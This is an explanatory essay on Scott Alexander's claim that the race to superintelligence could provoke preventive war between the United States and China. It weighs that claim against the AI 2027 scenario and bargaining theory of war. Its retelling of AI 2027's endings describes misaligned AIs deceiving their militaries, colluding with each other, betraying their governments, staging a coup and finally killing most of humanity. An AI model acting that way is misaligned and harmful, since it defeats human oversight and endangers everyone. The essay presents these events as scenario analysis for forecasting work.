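# Scott Alexander's argument that the approach of superintelligence could provoke war

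## What Alexander argued and what happens in AI 2027

In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that the months before a country obtains superintelligence may carry a risk of war. A rival that expects to lose permanently has a reason to strike first, and the leading country has a reason to use its advantage as soon as it has one. Alexander had just helped write *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might develop up to 2030. He listed what he had learned from the work in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, where this argument takes up four short paragraphs under the heading "A period of potential geopolitical instability".

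AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over any rival, including one with nuclear weapons. Students of war distinguish a preemptive attack, which answers an assault that the attacker believes to be imminent, from a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Alexander uses neither word, but the attack he describes is preventive. The country he imagines striking first is not under attack when it has to decide, but it expects that after a certain date it could no longer resist one.

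### The scenario and its dates

*AI 2027* appeared on 3 April 2025. Its lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors are Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Alexander, who rewrote the team's material to make it readable. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking after each what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and began again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis move by move, and on comments from more than 100 readers. Such exercises are good for finding moves that players find tempting, but they can't measure how often real governments would make them.

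AI 2027 explicitly presents the result as a forecast, not a recommendation. Its authors consider everything after 2026 much less firmly grounded than what comes before, and think the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

The year in the title has caused some confusion. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work. Their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the figure at 70 to 90%.

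In their latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) return to the original date. They all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. By then, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team in the world and no AI. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. A report by the evaluation group METR on the AI company Anthropic influenced their forecast most. From its estimates, they calculated that AI is already speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later. They now want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

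Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts METR's numbers but not the forecast. Tadepalli points out that METR measured the automation of AI research, which may not quickly lead to mastery of every other field, because progress there may have to wait for data from outside AI. This limited objection seems right, and it makes the date of superintelligence more uncertain than the date of the superhuman researcher.

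### The argument in four premises

Alexander's paragraphs are brisk and conversational. With the country expected to reach superintelligence first as the leader, and the rival expected to reach it later as the laggard, they come down to this:

1. The first state to have superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage over all others.
2. States foresee this, and foresee who is likely to be first, before anyone has arrived.
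3. The leader gains by using the advantage at once, while nobody else has it, and the laggard gains by acting before the advantage exists.
4. Unless the two strike a deal, one of them may therefore act.

He states the first two as conditions: *if* true superintelligence is possible, and *if* everybody realizes ahead of time what it means. For the third, he compares the situation to the early nuclear age, when one country had the bomb and another was about to get it. He adds that the leading government would not have to be bloodthirsty to use its advantage immediately, because superintelligence might let it bring about a "bloodless regime change" in the rival country. The scruples that restrain a nuclear power would therefore be less likely to stop it.

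In Alexander's example, the United States is on course to reach superintelligence three months before China. He writes that China may then go through a period of considering whether to give in or do something dramatic, and he offers kinetic strikes (physical attacks, such as with missiles) on American data centers as a tentative example. He doesn't predict war or give a probability for any outcome. In the best case, he says, the prospect of such a crisis gives both countries an opportunity to make a deal, perhaps one that sets up a peaceful international AI project. He leaves readers to decide how likely that is.

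A three-month lead would be small in most technologies, but it matters here because of another item on the same list. Alexander describes an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing burst of progress that begins once AI systems do most AI research. It reaches superintelligence in a year or so and happens almost entirely in software, so it produces a data center full of superintelligences in a world that has otherwise hardly changed. If the same progress took decades, the laggard would have little reason to panic over three months. Because the rest of the world has hardly changed, the laggard also still has missiles it can use.

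Alexander introduces the whole list as "my opinions only", which his co-authors do not necessarily share. The takeaway is therefore his own reading of the project, and the scenario may or may not support it.

### Hostile acts before the story divides

The two main companies in the story, both fictional, are OpenBrain, the American leader, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind. China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Its leader begins to nationalize AI research and to gather AI chips at one protected site beside a nuclear power plant. Some Communist Party members talk of blockading or invading Taiwan to cancel the West's advantage in chips, but China does neither.

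In their August 2026 review, the AI 2027 team still thought the 12% share and the six-month gap were about right, but the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also says that the scenario's major consolidation of Chinese AI companies does not seem to have happened.

In the story, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, an OpenBrain model that can triple the speed of the company's algorithmic research, in February 2027. The Americans notice, and the President retaliates by authorizing cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. But China has already hardened its main site, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

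In the story, the second premise comes true in August 2027. American defense officials ask whether a six-month lead in AI might leave an opponent "blind and defenseless", and Chinese leaders conclude that small differences in AI now will mean critical gaps in military power later. China is two months behind and has 10% of the world's compute, while American companies have 70%, including OpenBrain's 20%. AI speeds up American research by a factor of 25 and Chinese research by a factor of 10, so the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink.

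The White House draws up plans in case America's lead is threatened. The milder one is to seize the data centers of the trailing American companies and hand them to OpenBrain. The White House also asks the Pentagon to plan a physical attack on Chinese data centers as a last resort. In Beijing, doves propose another attempt at theft, and hawks urge action against Taiwan, which still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. China also has an obvious interest in an arms control treaty and approaches American diplomats about one, but the talks fail because Washington would rather extend its lead.

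### War and peace in the two endings

The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, OpenBrain's newest model. Researchers at OpenBrain have found signs that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Some argue that the United States could slow down without losing its lead only by sabotaging the Chinese project, which would probably take kinetic strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty. Both ideas seem extreme to the people in the room. The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, but in opposite directions.

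Neither ending contains a war between the United States and China, and neither contains a kinetic strike on a data center.

In the race ending, the committee votes to carry on. By November 2027 DeepCent is three months behind, the same gap as in Alexander's example. China's leader understands that the United States may soon be able to topple his government, and offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause development. The President refuses on the grounds that America is winning. Superintelligence arrives in December. During 2028 the AI systems on each side persuade their own military that the other is preparing terrible new weapons, and both countries arm rapidly. In 2029 they make peace by agreeing to replace their AIs with a single jointly designed successor. The agreement is a fraud, because the two misaligned AIs have bargained with each other to avoid a fight and the successor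 serves them. In mid-2030 it kills almost all of humanity.

The slowdown ending comes much closer to Alexander's takeaway. OpenBrain gives up its lead to build a safer model, and the government compensates by merging rival American companies into the project, giving OpenBrain five times DeepCent's compute. In December 2027 China fears that this advantage will become a lead it can never close. It wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if the Americans refuse. (AI 2027 cites the paper behind MAIM here, the theory that mutual sabotage of AI projects could work as a deterrent.) Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate, but agree on none of them. Meanwhile, each side sabotages the other with cyberattacks. The American attacks, and the precautions they force on DeepCent, slow the Chinese company by about 25% in December and 40% by February 2028.

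In February OpenBrain's AI warns the President that an all-out race could lead China to start a war, possibly a nuclear one, and that China is already making vague threats. He chooses to race anyway. The reasoning is that China may not fight, and that if it does, there will probably be time for a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. The United States has superintelligence in April. In July the two countries agree to a treaty drafted by their AIs, under which both will replace their chips with new ones that can only run AI bound to the agreement. AI 2027 says that by August "War has been averted for now".

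These two peaceful outcomes offer little comfort. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful path, so some of its good luck is deliberate. In both endings, the AIs make peace by bargaining with each other after human diplomats have failed, and the Chinese system betrays its own government. If AIs would not or could not strike such bargains, the two countries would remain heavily armed and have no treaty.

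### Where the story and the takeaway differ

In Alexander's example, the laggard bombs data centers. In AI 2027, it is the leader, the United States, that attempts sabotage and plans strikes on data centers before the story divides. China steals a model, argues about Taiwan and asks for a treaty, but its officials never discuss striking American data centers.

In AI 2027, China commits the first serious hostile act by stealing Agent-2, and the American cyberattacks retaliate for that theft. But theft serves a different purpose from destruction. It lets a country that is behind narrow the gap by copying the leader's model, without destroying anything and at far less risk than firing missiles. China is losing this option by August 2027, when it has lost its last spy inside OpenBrain, and its contingency planning grows more urgent that same month.

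The American plans also have a motive that the third premise leaves out. That premise gives the leader a reason to act once it has superintelligence, but in August 2027 nobody has it, and the Pentagon is already planning strikes to preserve the American lead. This is also preventive reasoning, but by the stronger side, so either side could start a war before superintelligence exists.

The race ending includes surprisingly little about the fourth premise. China asks for a deal when it is three months behind, and the United States refuses. This is exactly the situation in which Alexander expects China to consider something dramatic. AI 2027 shows China neither surrendering nor attacking, and when it next mentions China's military, both countries are arming. The United States is slow to act too. In the slowdown ending, it has superintelligence for about two years before the Chinese government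 falls, in 2030, to a bloodless coup that the AIs on both sides have long been planning.

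## Why an expected loss of power can make attack look rational

Alexander's first two premises are that superintelligence would give the first state to have it a decisive strategic advantage, and that both states see this coming. Even if both are true, his third and fourth premises face an obvious objection. War is destructive, so some settlement should leave both sides better off than fighting. If the United States is about to become overwhelmingly strong, it could promise China a good share of whatever comes next. Alexander mentions such a deal as the best case, but political scientists have long known a reason it may fail.

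### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when they know that war will harm both of them, and gave two main explanations. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and has reason to bluff. The second is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some bargain to war, but one of them will later have an incentive to break it, and no authority above states can enforce the bargain.

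Rivals have plenty of room to bluff about their AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellites can show a rival's data centers but not the algorithms running inside them. But Alexander's argument depends on the commitment problem, because he assumes that both sides know who is ahead.

In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state makes a demand in each period, and a declining state either accepts it or fights. The rising state would win a war now with probability p₁ and in any later period with a higher probability, p₂. Once it is stronger, it will demand as much as it can get without provoking a war. All it can offer in the meantime is everything at stake today. The declining state attacks if

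δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is its cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much it values the next period relative to this one. Roughly, it attacks when it expects to lose too much power relative to what a war would cost.

The declining state in this model fears the peace it will have to accept later, not an invasion. Alexander's laggard is in the same position. Neither side misreads the other or wants war for its own sake. Fearon's example is Russia before 1914, whose growing strength alarmed Germany and Austria-Hungary. Russian leaders might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but there was no point, because a stronger Russia would have pushed harder there anyway. Fearon doubts that this logic produced the First World War by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

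*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that the speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Bargaining breaks down when the shift within one period exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what remains to divide after each side gets what it could win by fighting. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate its rival a little at a time. An intelligence explosion would complete the whole shift within a few months, leaving little time to do this.

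### A worked example

In a simplified example with made-up numbers, two states compete over benefits worth 1 today and 9 in the future, and the winner of a war takes everything. The lagging state has a 40% chance of winning a war now, but only a 5% chance of winning one later. Fighting reduces its payoff by 0.1.

Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 = 3.9 to the laggard. If the laggard waits, the leader can give it everything at stake today, worth 1. Later, the leader has to offer only what the laggard could get by fighting then, which is 0.05 × 9 − 0.1 = 0.35. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.35 to the laggard, so it attacks.

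| Case | War now | Best peace on offer | Does the laggard attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| War costs 0.1 | 3.9 | 1.35 | Yes |
| War costs 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| War costs 0.1, and the laggard has an enforceable promise of a third of the future | 3.9 | 4 | No |

In the second case, the laggard can expect nothing later, because its threat to fight a hopeless and highly damaging war would not be credible. But today's concession alone is worth more to it than fighting. The laggard no longer attacks once the damage it would suffer from war exceeds 3, or 30% of everything at stake.

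In the third case, a promised share s of the future is enough if 1 + 9s ≥ 3.9, so s must be at least about 0.32. The leader would also prefer this deal to an immediate war, because it would keep about 6.1, compared with 5.9 from fighting if war reduces its payoff by 0.1 too. But once it is far ahead, it could break the promise and keep 8.65. The laggard can foresee this, so it won't accept the promise unless something will enforce it.

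The example overstates the laggard's case for attack in one respect, because it treats victory as final. A kinetic strike on data centers would probably only delay the leader, who could rebuild. That delay is worth much less than a 40% chance of controlling the whole future, unless the laggard can use it to catch up or to force a deal.

But some ways of attacking AI projects demand so little of a state that it may try them even with a tiny chance of success, argues Karl Mueller of the American research organization RAND in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). This reasoning supports cyberattacks and covert sabotage much more readily than missiles.

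### If victory costs the leader nothing

The prospect of a bloodless regime change, which tempts the leader in Alexander's account, also strengthens the laggard's reason to attack first.

In one of Powell's versions of the model, war destroys a fraction d of what the two sides are fighting over. If the declining state cares about the future almost as much as the present, it attacks when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning. In the example, where that chance falls from 0.4 to 0.05, the state attacks only if war would destroy less than about 26% of the total. The threshold is this low because the declining state keeps some bargaining power even when it is very weak. A later war would also hurt the leader, so the leader would rather make concessions than fight.

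A bloodless victory would take away that bargaining power. Suppose that a war now would still be destructive, but that the leading state could later win without destroying anything. With the same odds, attacking now is the better choice for the laggard unless it destroys more than 87.5% of the total. The calculation is crude, and few leaders would accept it for a war that might kill millions of people, but it shows why ordinary experience of rising powers may understate the pressure on a state facing a superintelligent rival.

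### Could the leader make its promise binding?

Fearon writes that a rising state can have an incentive to hand over or limit some of the sources of its new strength, because doing so may prevent an attack. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains for this reason. A state leading in AI could similarly share its models or give up some of its chips.

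Promises about the use of superintelligence are harder to believe. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do before it had superintelligence that would bind it afterward, when international pressure would no longer work. He does suggest that the United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create an AI without this safeguard. The treaty chips in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* rely on a related idea. Delaney doubts that Washington would want to constrain itself so tightly, and China would also need some way to verify that the safeguard was in place.

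### What the nuclear comparison shows

In Alexander's nuclear comparison, a country willing to use its nuclear weapons automatically wins every conflict with a country that has none. If the nuclear country knows its rival will have the bomb next year, it can attack now or accept "the whole Cold War". Powell describes a similar case, in which a state goes to war because deterring a threat forever would cost more than trying to remove it.

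The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, but it did not win every conflict in those years. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Mao's armies were winning the Chinese civil war. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, the Americans and their allies flew in supplies.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs also did not yet provide a decisive strategic advantage. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947 and around 50 a year later. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic offensive would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

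Alexander says that America held back "because we weren't psychos". Moral restraint surely played a part, but so did the small arsenal and the danger that the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe. The Americans also didn't know how little time they had, unlike the government in Alexander's dilemma, which knows its nuclear monopoly will end next year. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence analysts still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

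A few prominent people did want to use the American nuclear monopoly. Alexander writes that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack in 1947, but he gives no source for the date. In his best-known remark on the subject, von Neumann asked why the United States should bomb the Russians tomorrow rather than today. That remark is usually dated to 1950, after the monopoly had ended. It comes from a 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine, so the wording is secondhand, but according to the same obituary he also favored an attack before the Soviets had the bomb.

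In the years after 1945, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. Scholars disagree about whether this was advocating preventive war. Russell denied it for some years, but in a 1959 BBC interview he agreed that he had supported such a war, and said that nobody should make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out. His proposal was closer to a forced agreement than to the attack von Neumann favored, because he wanted to settle the terms while the West was still strong enough to enforce them.

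The United States faced a similar choice over China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping the program, but Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also studied air strikes and sabotage. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. A State Department study had found that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks, which in Fearon's terms means the expected shift was too small.

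Some states have attacked nuclear programs. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. In both cases Israel was the stronger side, the target was a single site, and the victim could do little to retaliate.

A leader in AI that attacked China would face a more dangerous opponent than the Soviet Union was in 1947, because China can retaliate with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union did not yet have. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* objects to the comparison on the grounds that a dominant state risks nuclear retaliation if it attacks a nuclear-armed challenger to stop it from developing AGI. The objection is strongest before superintelligence arrives, because the technology might be able to disable a rival's nuclear forces.

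### Which side is more likely to attack?

The most detailed study of the question is Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a working paper that later became a RAND report. They consider AGI, a lower threshold than superintelligence, and ask what the political consequences would be if technologists are right that AGI will radically change the balance of power.

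Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables in their framework:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in power;
- how well the different ways of attacking would work;
- what they would cost;
- whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable, including excessive demands that it may make once it is stronger.

The first three correspond closely to the numbers in the worked example. The fourth covers an assumption in the example, that the leader always takes as much as it can. A laggard that expected more generous treatment would value peace more and have less reason to attack.

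According to the RAND report, an attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that change will be rapid, and that the first mover's advantage will last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that is behind can hope to catch up. Burdette and Demelash recommend making attacks less effective by dispersing and hardening data centers and building spare capacity, so that progress doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites.

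*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes that the probability of such pressures leading to war is low in absolute terms, and that a preventive attack is more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. An earlier version of the paper reached both conclusions after examining three scenarios in which these pressures might lead to war.

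The commitment problem can explain the second finding, because a state with a temporary monopoly is also a declining state. Suppose it would win a war with probability 0.95 now and 0.5 after its rival catches up. With the stakes and low war cost of the earlier example, fighting now is worth 9.4 to it and peace is worth at most 5.4. It gains 4 by attacking, while the laggard in the earlier example gained 2.55. These odds are also made up, but a monopolist would have two advantages over a laggard, because it would be attacking from strength and would already know what its technology could do.

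Alexander gives both sides a motive, but his one modern example covers only China's choice while it is three months behind. Burdette and Demelash's ranking suggests that the other half of his third premise deserves at least as much attention. It also changes when the danger is likely to be greatest, because a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI would come after one state had AGI, though possibly before it had superintelligence. The low absolute probability doesn't contradict Alexander, who gives no number, and it may not apply to superintelligence, which would shift power more than AGI would.

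A country that is behind in AI may have better options than attacking. Mueller thinks China might choose to let the Americans reach AGI first and then follow quickly, believing it can put the technology to better use. It would then want to spy on American laboratories, so destroying them would be counterproductive. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and exploit an AGI built by a private company. Delaney adds that if China could still steal models deep into an intelligence explosion, the United States might never gain a large lead. But he notes China may have too little computing power to compete even with the same models.

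### A race modeled as a game

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, begins with a prisoner's dilemma that the United States and China play once. In such a game, each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In Root's version, mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

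Sabotage may stop well short of war, so this result supports only a mild form of Alexander's fourth premise. It also differs from Fearon's explanation in that neither side has to be rising or declining, since the temptation to sabotage comes from the payoffs Root assigns to each choice.

He then adds three complications: "wonder weapons" that follow a breakthrough in AGI, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. All three make the rivalry less stable. This is surprising for repeated play, because players who expect to meet again can often deter betrayal by punishing it. Fearon's article suggests why this might fail here. He imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition can't help them, because whoever is killed can't retaliate in the next round. A state that expected to lose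 its independence permanently would be in much the same position.

Root finds a possible way out when he adds shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI, or the spread of dangerous systems to others. These risks could make it worthwhile for the rivals to cooperate on preventing proliferation. If winning the race might destroy the winner, the leader gives up less by slowing down, and the laggard has less reason to suspect that the leader will secretly speed up again.

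## Whether states would expect a decisive lead and act on it

The commitment problem leads to war only if a state expects to lose a great deal of power. This condition is hard to meet for a state with nuclear weapons, because even a far richer and better-armed rival can't invade it safely. China would have to believe that American superintelligence could take away its ability to retaliate, or could bring down its government in a way that nuclear weapons can't prevent.

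### Can AI cancel a nuclear deterrent?

Fearon doubts that states would expect a decisive lead and act on it. In his chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, he uses "AGI" loosely for everything from current language models to superintelligence, so his objection applies directly to Alexander's first premise.

Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army first. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and American pressure hasn't stopped it from developing more weapons. By the same logic, an AI boom that made the American economy many times larger would not let the United States conquer China. To do that, it would need either a first strike that destroyed China's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defense against whatever survived.

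A first strike would have to find and destroy several submarines at once, along with truck-mounted missiles, bombers and buried stores of weapons. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligent planner could reliably estimate its chances of success. In a hypothetical attack that depends on 1,000 independent steps, each of which works 99.9% of the time, every step would work only about 37% of the time. A real plan would include backups, but without a full test the planners would have to guess which ones they needed.

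The defender can also make the problem harder by building decoys, disconnecting its weapons from outside networks, hiding warheads on the seabed or smuggling them into the attacker's country. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses. If AI made missile submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could shelter in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake, a suggestion Fearon credits to a colleague. A cyberattack on a rival's command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

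Fearon concedes that AI might weaken existing deterrents for a time, and that the arms race to restore them could be dangerous. The larger gap in his case concerns persuasion and subversion. He isn't sure what anyone could do about an AI able to brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, and he dismisses near-total control of public opinion as fanciful. Yet Alexander's "bloodless regime change" sounds more like these methods than like a missile strike, and in *AI 2027* the Chinese government falls to a coup. Nuclear weapons deter identifiable attackers but are much less useful against a conspiracy inside one's own government. Fearon gives good reasons to doubt conquest by force, but his case against subversion rests mainly on his judgment that it is unlikely.

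### A breakout that takes years

Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that AI could help a country disarm a nuclear rival in a first strike. The paper considers only technical feasibility, not politics. Pimpale argues that the necessary technologies already exist but are too expensive or too slow to deploy on the scale required. AI that automated most of the research, design and preparation for manufacture could change that, though only the United States and China could plausibly try.

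Missile defense is the hardest part. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If their failures are independent, it takes six interceptors to stop one warhead with 99% confidence, so 44 are enough for only seven warheads. Pimpale thinks AI could make it affordable to deploy thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. The attack would also have to land before the defender could respond. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast can arrive in under 10 minutes, while the defender's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the situation and order a response.

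Pimpale and Fearon disagree most about whether countermeasures would keep up with new systems. Fearon expects the defender to find cheap ways around any new system. Pimpale accepts that retaliation is usually easier than defense, but expects the side with better AI to adapt faster. Neither can settle this with public evidence, because much of the necessary information is secret.

However, one feature of Pimpale's plan fits badly with Alexander's second premise. The attack is most feasible in peacetime and without warning, when China and Russia keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and only a handful of their submarines at sea. A laggard that foresaw a decisive American lead would disperse its launchers and send more submarines on patrol. A state that hadn't noticed the danger would be easiest to disarm, but it would also have no reason to strike first.

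Pimpale estimates that a breakout would take two to five years even with a sufficient lead in AI. The analysis is set in the mid-2030s and does not assume that the AI is superintelligent. Superintelligence might design the weapons much faster, but somebody would still have to build the factories and launch the rockets, and the intelligence explosion Alexander describes leaves the physical world almost unchanged. If a decisive strategic advantage requires disarming China, it could therefore arrive years after superintelligence.

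The period of instability would then last for years instead of months. That should make a settlement easier, because a slower shift in power gives the leader more chances to compensate its rival. The laggard would also have time to catch up. Pimpale puts the current American lead in AI at seven months, so unless the gap grew, China would have equally good AI well before the American weapons were ready. The gap could well grow, because better AI speeds up the development of its successors and governments may stop the leaks that now keep rival laboratories close together. A long period also has its own risks, because thousands of rocket launches would be hard to conceal and would give China a visible deadline.

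American leaders have thought they were close to this kind of superiority before. A secret government study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The United States did not attack, though the finding was hedged and silos held only part of the Soviet arsenal. Still, the episode suggests that a state may decline to use an advantage it can't test.

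### Defenders have AI too

In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published a response to *AI 2027* on his website. He objected that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. In his view, other people and countries would use capable AI of their own to secure their computers, resist disease and see through manipulation.

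This objection is good if AI improves steadily, since a defender with slightly older AI may be nearly as capable as the attacker. It is weaker in an intelligence explosion, when AI that is a few months old may be no match for the newest. In *AI 2027*, a gap of only two months leaves Chinese AI far worse than American AI at speeding up research.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the speed itself. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that a technology changes the world only as people and organizations adopt it, which usually takes decades however quickly the underlying methods improve. On this view, a laboratory could make a spectacular breakthrough without much altering the balance of power for years. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the American think tank CNAS, similarly argues that a country with AGI would still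 have to turn it into wealth and military strength at a cost competitive with the alternatives, and might sometimes fail.

Armies adopt new technology slowly. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm is worth little until factories can build it and soldiers have trained with it. But software for cyberattacks can be used almost as soon as it is written. The first premise is therefore most plausible for a leader that could win with software and persuasion alone.

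### How mistaken beliefs could cause an attack

States may act on mistaken expectations. Mueller argues that what leaders believe about the pace of progress toward AGI and the consequences of reaching it matters more for deterrence than the reality. The editors of the collection note that even if a disarming strike is technically infeasible, a state may attack because it fears that its rival will soon be capable of one. Alexander could therefore be right about the danger of war even if Fearon is right about the weapons.

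Mueller is fairly calm about the risk of war, because wars between states are rare and leaders seldom knowingly take large risks in starting one. But he points to Japan in 1941, whose leaders began a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling much the same if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI. If instability depends on what leaders believe, it can begin before there is any technical basis for it, and it can end early if they stop expecting AGI to be decisive. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential. He admits that the American government has little control over this, because companies seeking investment have strong reasons to make grand claims.

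The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the dangerous period begins even earlier, in the long stretch before AGI, when states are unsure of one another's capabilities and intentions and are likely to assume the worst. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She proposes getting through this period faster and more openly. Governments would not have to publish their models, but rivals should be able to see test results and the scale of computing involved. AGI might then help keep the peace by simulating crises and warning leaders how the other side would interpret a move.

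Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a very long period of ambiguity. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the *AI 2027* team forecast in its November 2026 update, the wait could be only a year or two, which would be good news by her reasoning.

But openness addresses only private information, one of the two causes of war in Fearon's 1995 article. It does not solve the other, the commitment problem, and could make it worse. If both governments could see that the United States was three months from superintelligence, neither would misjudge the other, but China would still face the choice Alexander describes. Openness would help most if it showed that the two countries were equally close to superintelligence, or that getting there first would not be decisive.

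Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the speed Kreps recommends is itself the hazard. He expects that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. The Cold War took a long time to become somewhat stable, as the two sides worked out the idea of mutual destruction and their diplomats and officers learned to talk to each other. AI could transform the strategic situation in weeks or months. A government that believed its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless might then feel compelled to strike on incomplete information. Brundage calls this preemptive war, although it would usually be classed as preventive.

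Brundage thinks the danger is already growing as competing companies shorten their safety tests, and that it would get worse as the race speeds up. He would reduce it with common safety standards and a way to verify that everyone was following them. Fast progress would shorten the wait for superintelligence, as Kreps wants, but it would also leave rivals less time to set up channels for reassuring each other.

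Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think the uncertainty that worries Kreps would instead discourage dramatic action. They expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time. Even if one got ahead, nobody could be sure how large its lead was or how long it would last. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

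Both effects are probably real, and which one is stronger depends on how risky the action is for the government taking it. A missile attack on American data centers could bring nuclear retaliation, so a government that doubts an attack is necessary has a strong reason to wait. Covert sabotage is much less risky, and a government that suspects the worst may think it a reasonable precaution. Doubt restrains a government least when it believes this is its last chance to act, because waiting for better information would mean giving up the option.

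### What Washington and Beijing appear to believe

Alexander's second premise is about something governments will come to realize, and the evidence so far suggests that the United States and China are at different stages of realizing it. Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that American strategy already rests on the idea that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent advantage. On this view, the United States should go as fast as possible and deny China chips. Graylin accepts that the competition is real but thinks key parts of this view need a closer look.

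Statements by American officials and executives are imperfect evidence of what they believe. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that some who promote the race have sincere worries, while others want government contracts, looser regulation or a return on their investments. It also reports evidence that the usual American account misrepresents China's priorities.

CNAS is more cautious about those priorities. According to its report, AGI is rising on Beijing's agenda but is not the guiding aim of Chinese AI the way it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never become so. The report describes China's approach as a messy mixture that is still taking shape.

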